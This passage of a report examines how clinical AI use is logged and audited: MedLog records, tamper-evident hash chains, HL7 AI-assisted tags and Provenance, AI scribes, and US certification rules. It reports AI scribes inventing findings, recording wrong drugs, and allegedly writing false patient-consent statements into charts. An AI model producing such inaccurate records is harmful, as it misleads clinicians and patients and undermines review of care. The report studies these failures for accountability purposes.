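All four pilots tested MedLog for monitoring, in which developers pooled records to learn how a model behaves across many patients, and MedLog worked well for this. None of the pilots gave a record to an incident panel, a patient or a court to test whether it helped justify a single disputed decision, and none compared reviewers who had such a record with reviewers who did not. Only Bern's pilot involved outputs that treating clinicians received about their own patients. The case for using MedLog as evidence in a dispute therefore rests on its design.

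### Getting from thousands of records to one decision

Bern's thousand records per patient cover about 88 hours of runs at five-minute intervals, too many for a reviewer to read as a list. A viewer would have to find the last run before the clinician acted, display it in full and show the others as a trend. For the surgical patient, the viewer might open with the score of 12 from 02:10, show that the score was four minutes old when the nurse opened the chart, and list lactate as missing.

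The viewer would also have to hide information that wasn't available when the model made its prediction. For every laboratory input, Bern's research table includes both the time since the last test and the time until the next one. The developers calculated the second figure afterwards. It is useful for studying how clinicians order tests, but in an incident review it would reveal part of what happened next. Filtering by event time isn't enough to prevent this, because a field attached to a 03:25 prediction may contain information from 04:10.

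Even a correct value with a correct time can mislead. In March 2023 the Israeli health organisation Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood (this is not the lactate test). One of Clalit's models used the enzyme level to predict hospital admissions. The new kit gave a different range of results, and the monitoring system detected the shift in mid-2023. Clalit's simulation estimated that after 18 months the shift would change predicted risk by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients. This effect is small, but the same shift in a more important input could have mattered a good deal, and nothing in the patient's own chart would have revealed it.

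Reviewers also need to know which local rules were in force. Suppose a patient in Bern deteriorates in the first hour after admission and no alarm sounds. The score alone doesn't show whether the suppression rule was in effect by then, or who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that logs such decisions alongside technical events. It would record approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and changes to a system's settings, with the person responsible and the reason. They have built a small working version. In their hypothetical hospital example, clinicians use an AI tool to draft notes, and follow-up of abnormal results gets worse. Investigators would need to know which templates were active and when someone changed them, which a log of individual runs may not show.

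### What to keep, for how long and for whom

The developers expect a hospital's MedLog records to take up gigabytes or even terabytes a day. Bern reduced the storage needed by having its records point to cells in the hospital's database instead of copying the values, which also avoids creating a second store of sensitive data.

References are risky as evidence, though, because the record they point to can change. If the laboratory corrects a lactate result from 1.6 to 2.6 the next morning, a reviewer who follows the reference may see 2.6, a value the model never received. A hospital that stores references needs a database that keeps old versions, or a saved copy of the few inputs that matter most.

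Hospitals can also save space by logging less. The developers suggest keeping full records during pilots and after major updates, then logging only a sample of runs or those that meet a risk criterion. They would keep summaries long term and delete detailed material sooner. They acknowledge that risk-based sampling favours cases that already look unusual and could miss slow failures among apparently low-risk ones.

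Sampling is a sensible compromise for monitoring, but it can leave few records of uncommon cases. Only 2,122 of the New York records concerned evening appointments, so a random 1% sample would have contained about 21 of them. Sampling is much worse for a dispute about one patient. A system that kept only high-risk runs would have discarded the run that gave the surgical patient a score of 12, because it looked routine at 02:10.

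Early deletion causes similar trouble. ASTM's standard for health audit logs calls for keeping audit data as long as the medical record, and for at least ten years or until two years after a child reaches adulthood. It is debatable whether a model's detailed traces count as audit data, but if a hospital deletes them after ninety days, they will be gone long before most malpractice investigations begin. A reasonable minimum would be to keep the inputs, model version and output of every run that could affect care as long as the medical record, and to delete only the bulky intermediate material sooner.

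Access is another difficulty because MedLog records identify patients and show in detail how individual clinicians respond to a model, including each alert they ignored. MedLog's developers call for encryption, role-based access, and a record of who reads the log. They also want clinicians well represented on the body that governs MedLog, since staff may see the system as a threat to their professional autonomy.

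Vendors also worry that, with enough of a model's inputs and outputs, a rival could train an imitation of it and an attacker might work out whose data it was trained on. MedLog's developers suggest agreements against reverse engineering. These would be understandable, but a hospital should make sure they don't stop it from showing patients the records of their own care.

The developers would keep MedLog separate from the legal medical record. An output that influences care would go into the EHR, and MedLog would hold a pointer to it. The separation would also keep MedLog outside HIPAA's designated record set, the part of a hospital's files that patients have a right to inspect. The developers also imagine patients downloading their AI interactions along with their other health data, but under this separation patients could do so only if the hospital chose to offer it.

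Separation probably wouldn't keep the records out of a lawsuit, any more than it has for ordinary audit logs.

Even a carefully run MedLog system would have gaps. It cannot capture a doctor's question to a consumer chatbot on a personal phone. Outcomes may occur months later in another hospital, and even when the data arrive, it may be unclear which of several AI messages influenced the patient's care. AI agents that break a task into many steps and call other models need linked records, and MedLog's developers have not yet demonstrated logging for such agents. The developers also warn that people may start trying to improve the metrics rather than patient care. A hospital could reduce its recorded adverse events by narrowing what it logs.

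### Revealing later changes

Write-once messages prevent ordinary users from editing a record, but an administrator with access to the database may still be able to. In the surgical case, someone who wanted to blame the nurse could change the score from 12 to 42, just above the threshold for calling a doctor. A common way to expose such a change is to attach to each entry a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the entry's data. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing even one digit produces a different one.

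*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) applies the idea to a language model that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. Each log entry would include the time, the user, the question, the documents the system retrieved and its reasoning steps, though these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The full entries would stay in the hospital's secure storage, and only a hash of each would go to a permissioned ledger, a record that approved institutions maintain together.

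In Alu and Oluwadare's example, a doctor asks how much fluid to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system logs the guideline passage the answer was based on, and it also logs every update to its guideline library. A reviewer could therefore see what guidance the doctor had at the time, even if the guideline later changed. Alu and Oluwadare have neither built nor tested this design.

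A hash exposes a change to one entry. To expose missing or rearranged entries too, software can link the hashes into a chain by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next. Writing *H* for the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the surgical ward's model runs every five minutes. The 02:10 entry contains the score of 12 and has a hash beginning a91f. The 02:15 entry stores that hash with its own data and has a hash beginning 5c07, which the 02:20 entry stores. The next day, someone changes the score in the 02:10 entry from 12 to 42.

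1. A checking program recalculates the hash of the 02:10 entry and gets 77b0. This does not match the stored a91f, so the program flags the entry.
2. If the culprit has replaced the stored hash with 77b0 as well, the program finds that the 02:15 entry still refers to a91f.
3. If the culprit corrects that reference, the hash of the 02:15 entry changes and no longer matches the one in the 02:20 entry. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every later entry.

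Deleting the 02:10 entry also fails, because the 02:15 entry would refer to a hash that no longer exists. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a program of this kind on 2,000 altered logs. A quarter had an edited entry, and the others had entries deleted, inserted or reordered. The program detected every alteration. As Nakrani points out, this follows from how the chain works, so the test mainly confirmed that the software had no obvious faults.

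The third step is weak because a computer can easily recalculate every later entry, so someone who controls the whole log can produce a false chain that passes every check. They could also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *ClinGuard*, a proposed control system for AI agents that arrange care, such as a patient's move to a nursing facility. The system would regularly publish the latest hash to an outside witness. If the witness holds the hash from 02:20, a rewritten chain will not match it. ClinGuard also requires storage that nobody can overwrite and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff.

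The longer the hospital waits between publishing hashes, the more time someone has to alter the log undetected. If it sends its latest hash to the witness each midnight, someone could alter the 02:10 entry at 06:00, after the surgical patient collapsed at 05:40, and rebuild the chain before any outsider had a copy of the original hash. Publishing every few minutes would reduce that window to a few minutes.

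In Wu and colleagues' bench tests, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. At that rate, checking all of Bern's records would take about a second and a half. The tests used stored data on one workstation, and ClinGuard has not run in live care.

Wu and colleagues think a single hospital's log does not need a shared ledger like the one Alu and Oluwadare propose, because it would add cost without making the record more trustworthy. They consider a shared ledger useful only when the parties have no common authority, such as a hospital and an insurer. A hospital and its AI vendor are arguably in that position too, since each may blame the other after an injury. It might be simpler, though, for each to send the other its latest hash every few minutes.

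ClinGuard blocks an action if it cannot write to its ledger, whereas MedLog's developers want the model and its alerts to continue even when logging fails. Blocking makes sense for a referral that can wait an hour, but a deterioration alarm should sound even if logging is down, and the hospital should then record the gap in the log.

Version 0.0.1 of MedLog does not list a hash among its message fields, so a hospital would have to add the hash chain itself. The two should work well together because MedLog adds outcomes and corrections as new messages, which extend a chain without breaking it. If the chain contains only the hash of a large trace, the hospital can delete the trace later and the remaining entries will still verify. Storing a hash of a laboratory value behind a pointer would also reveal whether the value had changed, although it couldn't recover the original.

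Nakrani's guarantee assumes that the software recorded events accurately, because a hash chain cannot correct an entry that was wrong from the start. If a fault had put 42 on the nurse's screen but 12 in the log, every hash would still be valid.

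## Marking AI's part in the chart

MedLog keeps its records outside the chart, but much of what AI produces ends up inside it. For example, a language model drafts a visit note, or a program copies a blood test result from a scanned letter, and a clinician signs it. The signed material usually looks like anything else in the chart, so a reviewer a year later may mistake a sentence that the AI wrote and the doctor didn't delete for the doctor's own observation.

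HL7, a standards organisation for health data, is working on a way to mark AI's part in a chart. Its FHIR standard (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) lets different electronic health record systems exchange data by dividing a chart into small units called resources. A blood test result is one resource and a procedure is another, and each has standard fields that any FHIR program can read. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide that went to ballot in January 2026, explains how to record AI's role in creating or changing a resource.

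### From a tag to a full history

The ballot version has four levels of detail.

| Level | What it records |
|---|---|
| Tagging | That AI was involved |
| Models | Which model and version, and how its developers trained it |
| Data sources | The patient data, guidelines and instructions the model received |
| Process | The people and systems that took part, their roles, and any steps to reduce bias |

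The tag is a code, AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software can attach it to a whole resource or to one of the resource's elements. In one of the guide's examples, a diagnostic report has the tag only on its conclusion, a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. A reader can tell that AI supplied the conclusion but had no part in the rest of the report.

AIAST does not show which model was involved, how much it contributed or whether anyone checked the output. The ballot version included experimental codes to add some context, but HL7 has since removed them. The details go into a separate resource called Provenance, which has a time and links to:

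- the output, meaning the resource or element that the AI created or changed
- the AI system, with its manufacturer, version and (if there is one) model card
- any person who checked the output, listed as a verifier
- the data the AI received, such as earlier test results
- the prompt, which is the text that tells a language model what to do.

In the ballot version, HL7 warned that the fullest level is "very verbose" and may not be worth recording once a hospital has finished trying out a new model. That is sensible advice about storage, but following it could make complaints harder to investigate. The hospital's most detailed records would come from the trial weeks, when staff were watching the model most closely, and its records from the years of routine use would be much thinner.

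By mid-2026 HL7 had reduced the four levels to two, tagging and Provenance, and allowed software to use either. John Moehrke, who co-wrote the guide, had come to favour requiring the tag. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a public walkthrough that August, reports his argument that without a tag, software has to keep searching for Provenance records that may not exist. HL7's November 2026 build makes the tag mandatory and Provenance optional. HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026) includes a request to publish that version for trial use.

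A chart can therefore comply with the latest guide and still contain no record of which model wrote something or who checked it.

The tag also depends on each system to declare its own use of AI accurately, and HL7 offers no method for detecting undeclared use. If a doctor pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot, nothing prompts the EHR to tag it, so a missing tag is weak evidence that a human wrote the text. The tag is also likely to appear too often, because HL7 defines AI broadly enough to include any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. If half the chart has the tag, readers will probably stop noticing it.

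### A blood test copied from a PDF

In the HL7 guide's example, a provider receives a laboratory report as a PDF. An AI reads it and creates two resources, one for the patient, Alton Walsh, and one for his HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months. The result is 9.4%, above the reference range of 4.0 to 6.0%, and its status is "final".

A doctor who saw 9.4% would normally start or step up treatment for diabetes. But suppose the PDF showed 5.4%, which is normal, and the AI misread one digit. A tag would show a reviewer that AI had handled the number. The reviewer could then follow the Provenance record to the PDF, where the mistake would be obvious.

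It is harder to tell whether anyone checked the number before the doctor relied on it. The guide's index describes the example's Provenance record as "verified by a human", but the record lists only the AI, as author. It also has no prompt or model card. The AI's work is dated October 2023, sixteen months before the blood test it supposedly copied. The test's name is for a measurement in mass per volume, but the value is a percentage. Only the PDF could show whether the laboratory or the AI introduced that mismatch.

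These slips are in sample data about an imaginary patient, but similar ones in a real chart would leave a reviewer unable to tell whether a person had compared the result with the PDF. Even a verifier's name would leave some doubt. Another of the guide's examples lists a practitioner as verifier next to the AI author, which shows that the software recorded a check by that person but not what the check involved.

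Provenance is most useful when a model has a fault that may affect many patients. If the practice learns that its AI misreads decimal points, it can search for every Provenance record linked to that AI and retrieve only that AI's results to review. As HL7 points out, a result on the list isn't necessarily wrong. The practice can also search by input, for example for everything that came from a faulty prompt, as long as its software stored the prompt as a separate document rather than copying it into each Provenance record. A practice that had applied only tags would have to review everything that involved any AI.

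In the 2025 blog post *AI Assisted Patient Appointment Traceability*, Moehrke describes an AI that searches a patient's whole history before an appointment and uses only part of it. The audit log records the search, while Provenance records only the data the AI treated as relevant. This difference matters when someone complains that the AI overlooked something, such as an old allergy. Provenance would omit the allergy whether the AI never retrieved it or retrieved it and set it aside. The audit log could help an investigator tell which happened, but it typically keeps the search terms and not the results, so the investigator has to run the search again on a chart that may have changed.

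Two German practices with about ten doctors already use the guide for dictated notes. One program turns speech into text, another replaces identifying details, and a language model suggests chart entries. Once the doctor approves the suggestions, the software saves them with a Provenance record. Malte Sussdorff, the engineer responsible, is building a screen with a small "AI assisted" marker next to each affected field. Clicking the marker will open the Provenance record, so doctors can skip the details unless something looks odd.

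The guide does not explain how to record a chain of AI systems like this one. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource, with its own Provenance record, before passing it to the language model. If the chart is wrong, a reviewer can see whether the mistake was already in the transcript.

### Tracing a sentence back to the visit

AI scribes raise the same problem on a larger scale. A scribe records a visit, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) points out that one visit can produce audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft note and system logs. Since AI drafted nearly all of the finished note, labeling it as AI-drafted does little to help a reviewer who doubts one sentence and needs to know where it came from.

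To make this possible, the software can divide the transcript into numbered passages with start and end times. When the model drafts a sentence, the software stores the numbers of the passages it is based on. When someone clicks the sentence, a viewer can then highlight those passages and play the matching audio. At the August walkthrough, developers discussed a team that stored such references in the chart entries. Sam Schifman, another of the guide's authors, thought they belonged in Provenance, where they wouldn't clutter the entries for readers who didn't need them.

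In a hypothetical visit, a woman tells her doctor about panic attacks and poor sleep. The doctor suggests hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. The scribe wrongly transcribes this as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and the draft note repeats the error. The doctor signs the note and later writes the prescription from it. The woman faints a few days after starting the tablets.

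A reviewer who clicks the drug name in the note goes to the transcript, which has the same wrong drug. Only the audio shows that the doctor named the right one. If the clinic has deleted any of these records, part of the explanation is missing.

| Deleted | What a reviewer can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Audio | Whether the doctor said the wrong drug or the software misheard it |
| Transcript | Whether the mistake arose in transcribing the speech or in drafting the note |
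| First draft | What the doctor changed before signing |

The first draft can be good evidence that the doctor reviewed the note. If the scribe had written hydralazine and the doctor had corrected it, comparing the draft with the signed note would prove that the doctor had read at least that line. Without the draft, readers can't see the doctor's edits. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have read it closely and found nothing to change.

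A source link may lead to a passage that mentions the right subject but doesn't support the claim. And if the note leaves out the panic attacks, there is no sentence to click. A viewer could partly deal with omissions by marking transcript passages that no sentence in the note uses, though many of these would be small talk.

### Ontario's test of twenty scribes

Omissions were the most widespread problem in a test of the AI scribes that Ontario approved for its health-care providers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose them. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, gave all bidders the same two simulated recordings of visits, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies judged whether each scribe's notes were accurate and complete. The auditors reviewed the evaluators' comments on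 the 20 approved vendors but did not run their own test.

All 20 had produced at least one kind of error:

- Nine made things up. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious, although nobody had discussed either. Others added blood tests or a referral for therapy.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six did so in both.

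Sentence-level links would probably have exposed many of the invented findings, because no passage in the transcript could support them. They would have exposed a wrong drug only if the transcript named the correct one. They would not have revealed the missing mental health details unless the viewer also marked unused passages.

The figures count vendors with at least one error of a given kind, so they don't show how often a scribe makes mistakes, and two recordings are too few to estimate that. No treating doctor had corrected the drafts. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the test is dated, and newer scribes may do considerably better. The scribes' real performance may also have been worse than the test showed, because the vendors produced their notes offline. They signed statements that the notes were unedited, but the auditors warned that a vendor could have run a recording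 several times or altered the output.

Accuracy hardly affected which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a domestic presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and because there was no minimum, a vendor could have scored zero and still passed. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, physicians who use scribes argue that the bigger finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on unverified information from vendors. Both findings matter in a later dispute, because a doctor who defends a note by citing the province's approval of the scribe would be relying on a process that tested accuracy only lightly.

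The province relied on doctors' own review as a safeguard. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to check each note, but the AI scribes didn't have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended building in this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed and committed to exploring with vendors whether future contracts could require it.

A confirmation button would create a time-stamped statement, but it would be poor evidence of careful reading. A signature already has much the same meaning. UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation* tells clinicians that signing a note attests that it is accurate and complete. In *AI in clinical documentation*, Castro (2026), a physician, objects that clicking "sign" is not authorship and calls for audit trails that demonstrate meaningful engagement, but doesn't specify what they would contain. Two candidates are edits to the draft and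 a record that the doctor opened the source passage for a new drug, either of which would be more persuasive than a second click.

Shelley Spence, the auditor general, wasn't speaking in her normal voice when her own doctor used an AI scribe, and she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026).

### The consent statements in the Sharp lawsuit

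Jose Saucedo's lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, concerns a sentence that he says was false from the start (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge, an AI scribe, to record his July 2025 appointment without telling him, and that he found out only when he read his notes.

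According to the complaint, Abridge automatically wrote in charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this had not happened. The suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. It seeks damages, corrections to the medical records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp told de Marco that it could not comment on pending litigation, and she reports the allegations as unproven.

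If the allegations are true, the signed chart contained a false statement that protected the hospital, and nothing in the wording showed that software had supplied it. An AIAST tag on the statement would have shown Saucedo and any reviewer that it came from AI. A source link might also have shown that nothing in the transcript supported it.

Even so, a transcript without a consent passage wouldn't prove that the clinic had failed to ask. California requires everyone to agree before a confidential conversation is recorded, so staff who follow the rule would ask before switching the recorder on, and the transcript may not capture the patient's answer. A consent sentence that the scribe adds to every note isn't evidence that a particular patient agreed. A better record would be a separate entry by the person who asked, with a time before the recording began.

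Saucedo also alleges that the clinic told him his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* dates the complaint to late November, four months after the appointment. If the vendor deleted the audio on that schedule, the best evidence of what people said in the room was gone before the case began.

### Keeping drafts or keeping the chart clean

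Saucedo's case can be used to argue for or against short retention periods for recordings. A short period limits the harm from a recording the patient never agreed to, but it also makes the note harder to check.

People can't test the note unless the audio, the transcript, the first draft and any confidence scores are kept. The woman with the wrong tablets needs them to show that the error began with the software or the doctor, and the doctor may need them to show that it didn't. A hospital that finds its AI scribe confuses two drug names can use these records to look for other patients with the same problem.

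Lawyers who advise hospitals tend to see the risks of keeping too much. James Flynn, of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, would ask whether an AI output materially informed a clinical decision or documented one. He thinks prompts and confidence scores may be useful for an audit but don't belong beside the note, where they "muddy" the narrative. He also warns that keeping too much creates exposure in litigation. A draft might include a diagnosis that the doctor considered and reasonably deleted, and after a bad outcome, a plaintiff's lawyer could present it as a warning the doctor ignored.

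The clinical argument for a clean chart is stronger than the legal one. The next doctor needs to find the current drug and the reason for it. Three versions of the note and forty minutes of transcript in the chart would slow that search and could lead someone to act on a discarded draft.

Shah proposes storing the material separately. Clinician-reviewed content would go into the chart, drafts and advisory output would follow a retention policy, and system logs and confidence scores would go into technical files. The AI records would form a separate repository, intended to show that the hospital managed the risk responsibly.

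Keeping the draft and transcript outside the chart deals well with the clinical objection, because the chart stays readable and a link from the note can take an authorised reviewer to both. Like MedLog's separate records, it does much less about litigation. *Always On*, from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, advises practices to adopt policies for keeping and destroying audio and to have lawyers examine how scribes fit with discovery rules. Such a policy at least lets a hospital show that it deleted a recording on schedule and not because a patient had complained.

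Patients may also find separately stored material harder to get, as they might with MedLog. Their right of access under HIPAA doesn't cover drafts. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* says that the right may or may not cover a recording or transcript, depending on how and when clinicians use it, and advises providers to decide this in advance. A clinic that keeps recordings to defend its notes but refuses to give them to the patients recorded would have trouble presenting this as accountability.

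Flynn's test is harder to apply to advice that a doctor reads and then discards. In Moehrke's 2025 version of the appointment example, the AI's analysis of the blood tests went into the patient's record. In the version that HL7 had adopted by October 2026, the doctor still goes through the analysis with the patient, but only the doctor's final report stays in the chart. The analysis clearly informs the decision, so by Flynn's test it should be kept. Provenance would still identify the model, its settings and the data it used, but rerunning the model might not reproduce what the doctor read.

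Who holds the recordings and transcripts, and why, matters to patients as much as how long they are kept. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a suit, filed on 20 November 2026, alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital recorded children's visits without meaningful notice. The suit also alleges that the AI vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from the visits to improve its commercial models. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a similar proposed class action, which accuses Allegheny Health Network of telling patients about the AI tool but not that their conversations would go to Abridge, which could keep them for commercial purposes. If a hospital keeps a restricted copy to check its notes, these allegations are a reason to tell patients about it before the recording starts and to bar the vendor from using it for anything else,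 but not a reason to stop keeping it.

A hospital could reasonably delete audio sooner than text, since audio is the most intrusive material and takes up the most space. It should still keep the audio long enough for the patient to read the note and dispute it, and any complaint should stop the deletion. A month is short for a patient who doesn't look at the notes until the next appointment. The first draft and transcript take up little space and could stay in the separate repository for as long as the hospital keeps the signed note.

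## US federal rules on audit reports and model information

Federal certification requires EHR vendors to build in certain displays, while using MedLog or HL7's tags is voluntary. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also called ASTP in recent years, sets the certification criteria. Vendors may sell uncertified software, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified EHR in 2024.

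Since January 2025, certified software has had to offer a report of who did what in the charts and a description of any predictive model the vendor supplies. From 28 December 2026, the description is no longer required, but the report still is.

### The required audit trail viewer

HIPAA's audit-control rule requires hospitals to record activity but does not specify how their software should display it. To meet the certification criterion for audit reports, 45 CFR 170.315(d)(3), software must in effect include a basic audit trail viewer. It must let a user create a report for a chosen period and sort the entries by each kind of data that the log has to contain, such as the time, the patient, the user and the type of action.

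Under a companion criterion, the software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log. If the vendor allows hospitals to switch logging off, only a limited set of users may do so, and the log must record that they did.

For the man who collapsed on the surgical ward, a reviewer could run a report from midnight to 06:30 and sort it by patient. The man's entries would appear together, from the score a program wrote at 02:10 to the nurse's edit at 06:12. Sorting the same report by user would show which other charts the nurse opened that night. A defence lawyer could use that to show how busy the nurse was.

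Neither view would contain the score of 12, because the log does not have to record a model's output. An EHR can therefore pass certification with a viewer that shows when the model's program ran but not what it returned.

### Thirty-one facts about a model

ONC added the model descriptions in its HTI-1 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), which covers what ONC calls predictive decision support interventions. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which requires "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". The ward's deterioration model fits this definition, but a warning that appears whenever a patient's lactate exceeds a fixed limit does not, because a person wrote the rule that triggers it.

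The vendor had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Together they make up a standard model card. They fall into nine groups, and the table gives invented entries for each group, using the ward's model as the example.

| Group | What the vendor had to describe | Entry for the ward's model |
|---|---|---|
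| Output | The developer, the funder and what the output means | Risk of critical illness in the next 12 hours, from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | The intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Prompts nurses to call a doctor; adults on general wards |
| Cautions | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | Less reliable without a lactate result from the past 12 hours |
| Development | Whose data trained the model, which inputs it uses and how well the data match the intended setting | 240,000 admissions, few of them after bowel surgery |
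| Fairness | Steps to reduce bias | Compared error rates by age, sex and race |
| External validation | Who tested the model on outside data, and where | A university team, on medical wards at two hospitals |
| Performance | Results for accuracy and fairness, and any studies of patient outcomes | AUROC 0.82; 60% of patients who deteriorate score 40 or more |
| Monitoring | How someone checks the model after installation, and local results | Every three months; no local results yet |
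| Updates | How often the vendor updates and corrects the model | Every six months |

A vendor could mark some of the most useful entries as unavailable, including external validation and local results. The rule also let vendors choose the accuracy measure, so a vendor could have complied by reporting only the AUROC.

The list for rule-based alerts was shorter. It covered a citation, the developer, the funder, the release date, and whether the alert used demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments.

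HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says that vendors had to write the descriptions in plain language, and that software could show them directly, after further clicks or through a link. A nurse might therefore see the score but never see the caution about lactate. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) says that all clinical users can have access, and encourages clinicians to ask their leadership and their EHR developer to "show me the source attributes!" This advice suggests ONC didn't expect clinicians to find the page on their own.

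HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did so. However, it gave access to the source attributes to the software's users, not to patients. A patient would have had to ask the hospital for them or obtain them in a lawsuit.

Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty also applied only when a vendor supplied the tool as part of its certified software. If the hospital's own data scientists had built the deterioration model, or the hospital had bought it separately from another company, nobody would have had to fill in the 31 entries.

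### From an average to one patient

Suppose the ward's reviewers open the source attributes three weeks after the collapse. In the performance entry, they read that 60% of patients who deteriorate score 40 or more, that 10% of patients who don't deteriorate score that high, and that 3% of all patients deteriorate. From those figures they can calculate the chance that a patient who scores below 40 will deteriorate.

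Among 1,000 patients, 30 deteriorate, and the model gives 18 of them a score of at least 40. The other 12 score lower. Of the 970 who stay well, 873 also score below 40. The low-scoring group therefore has 885 patients, of whom 12 deteriorate:

12 / (12 + 873) ≈ 1.4%

A score below 40 lowers the estimated risk from 3% to 1.4%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. By the same figures, the model misses two in five of the patients it should find. A nurse who knew this would have had a good reason to give more weight to a patient's sweating and confusion than to the score.

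But 1.4% is an average over everyone who scores below 40, so it doesn't distinguish a score of 12 from one of 39, or a patient who looks well from one who is confused. The source attributes are the same for every patient on the ward, whatever their score.

They can still change who is accountable for the decision. If the model's training data included few patients recovering from bowel surgery, the reviewers should ask why the hospital used the model on a surgical ward and what it told the nurses about that weakness. The nurse can't reasonably be blamed for a limitation that only the governance committee had read about.

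HTI-1 required the descriptions to be up to date, which suits a clinician using the model today but can mislead someone reviewing last month's care. The vendor has updated the ward's model since the collapse, so the current page may describe a version that catches 75% of deteriorating patients. The reviewers need the page as it stood on the night of the collapse. A hospital could solve this with little effort by saving a dated copy of the page with every new version of the model and putting the version number in the decision record.

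### Feedback on alerts, but not on models

One HTI-1 requirement comes closer to recording a decision. Certified software must let users give electronic feedback on certain interventions and let a limited set of users export that feedback in a machine-readable format. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user, the date and the location.

In another invented case on the same ward, the EHR warns a doctor that a new antibiotic may be dangerous because the patient is allergic to penicillin. The doctor overrides the warning and types "tolerated this drug last year". The export would list the warning, the override, the comment, the doctor's name, the date and the ward.

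The requirement applies only to "evidence-based" interventions, ONC's term for alerts based on written rules rather than a trained model. If the penicillin warning had come from a predictive model, the vendor wouldn't have had to provide a feedback function. This seems backwards, because reviewers need a clinician's comment from the time much more for a predictive tool than for a written rule, which anyone can read later to see why it fired.

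Even for rule-based alerts, the required fields include neither the patient nor the time of day. A quality team can use such an export to find a warning that doctors override 95% of the time. An investigator would probably also need the audit log to link a specific override to a patient, unless the vendor had added more fields. The wording also allows a vendor to record nothing when a clinician reads an alert and gives no feedback.

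### HTI-5

ONC proposed undoing much of this on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the source-attribute requirement took effect. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including one revision that dropped the model cards. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* also lists all 13 privacy and security criteria for removal, including those on audit reports, tamper-resistant logging and auditing actions on health information.

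HIPAA would still have required hospitals to keep logs, but a vendor could have obtained certification for an EHR that couldn't sort those logs into a readable report.

ONC said it was dropping the model cards partly because developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with them, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory approach to AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. For the package as a whole, ONC argued that the criteria it was cutting were already well established in products, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview* (2026) estimated that the proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million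 hours in the first year, or about 4,000 per developer. That estimate covers every proposed cut, so it doesn't show how much work the model cards took.

The low use is plausible, since a nurse with several sick patients is unlikely to read 31 entries about a model. It is less convincing as a reason to abolish the requirement, because the reports came from developers, who bore the cost of compliance, and bedside clinicians were not the only possible readers. A governance committee might open the page once before approving a model, and an incident reviewer might open it once after an injury. A count of clinical users would largely miss these readers, who have the most use for the page.

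ONC's argument that market practice has made many criteria unnecessary also fits the model cards poorly, because they had been required for only twelve months. The argument works for a function such as recording family health history, which vendors have offered for years.

More than 6,400 public comments arrived before the deadline of 27 February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements and the privacy and security criteria unchanged. It warned that removing the security criteria could wrongly shift risk and cost from developers to providers. Hospital and clinician commenters made a similar objection about the model cards, arguing that without a standard disclosure, each hospital would have to vet AI for itself.

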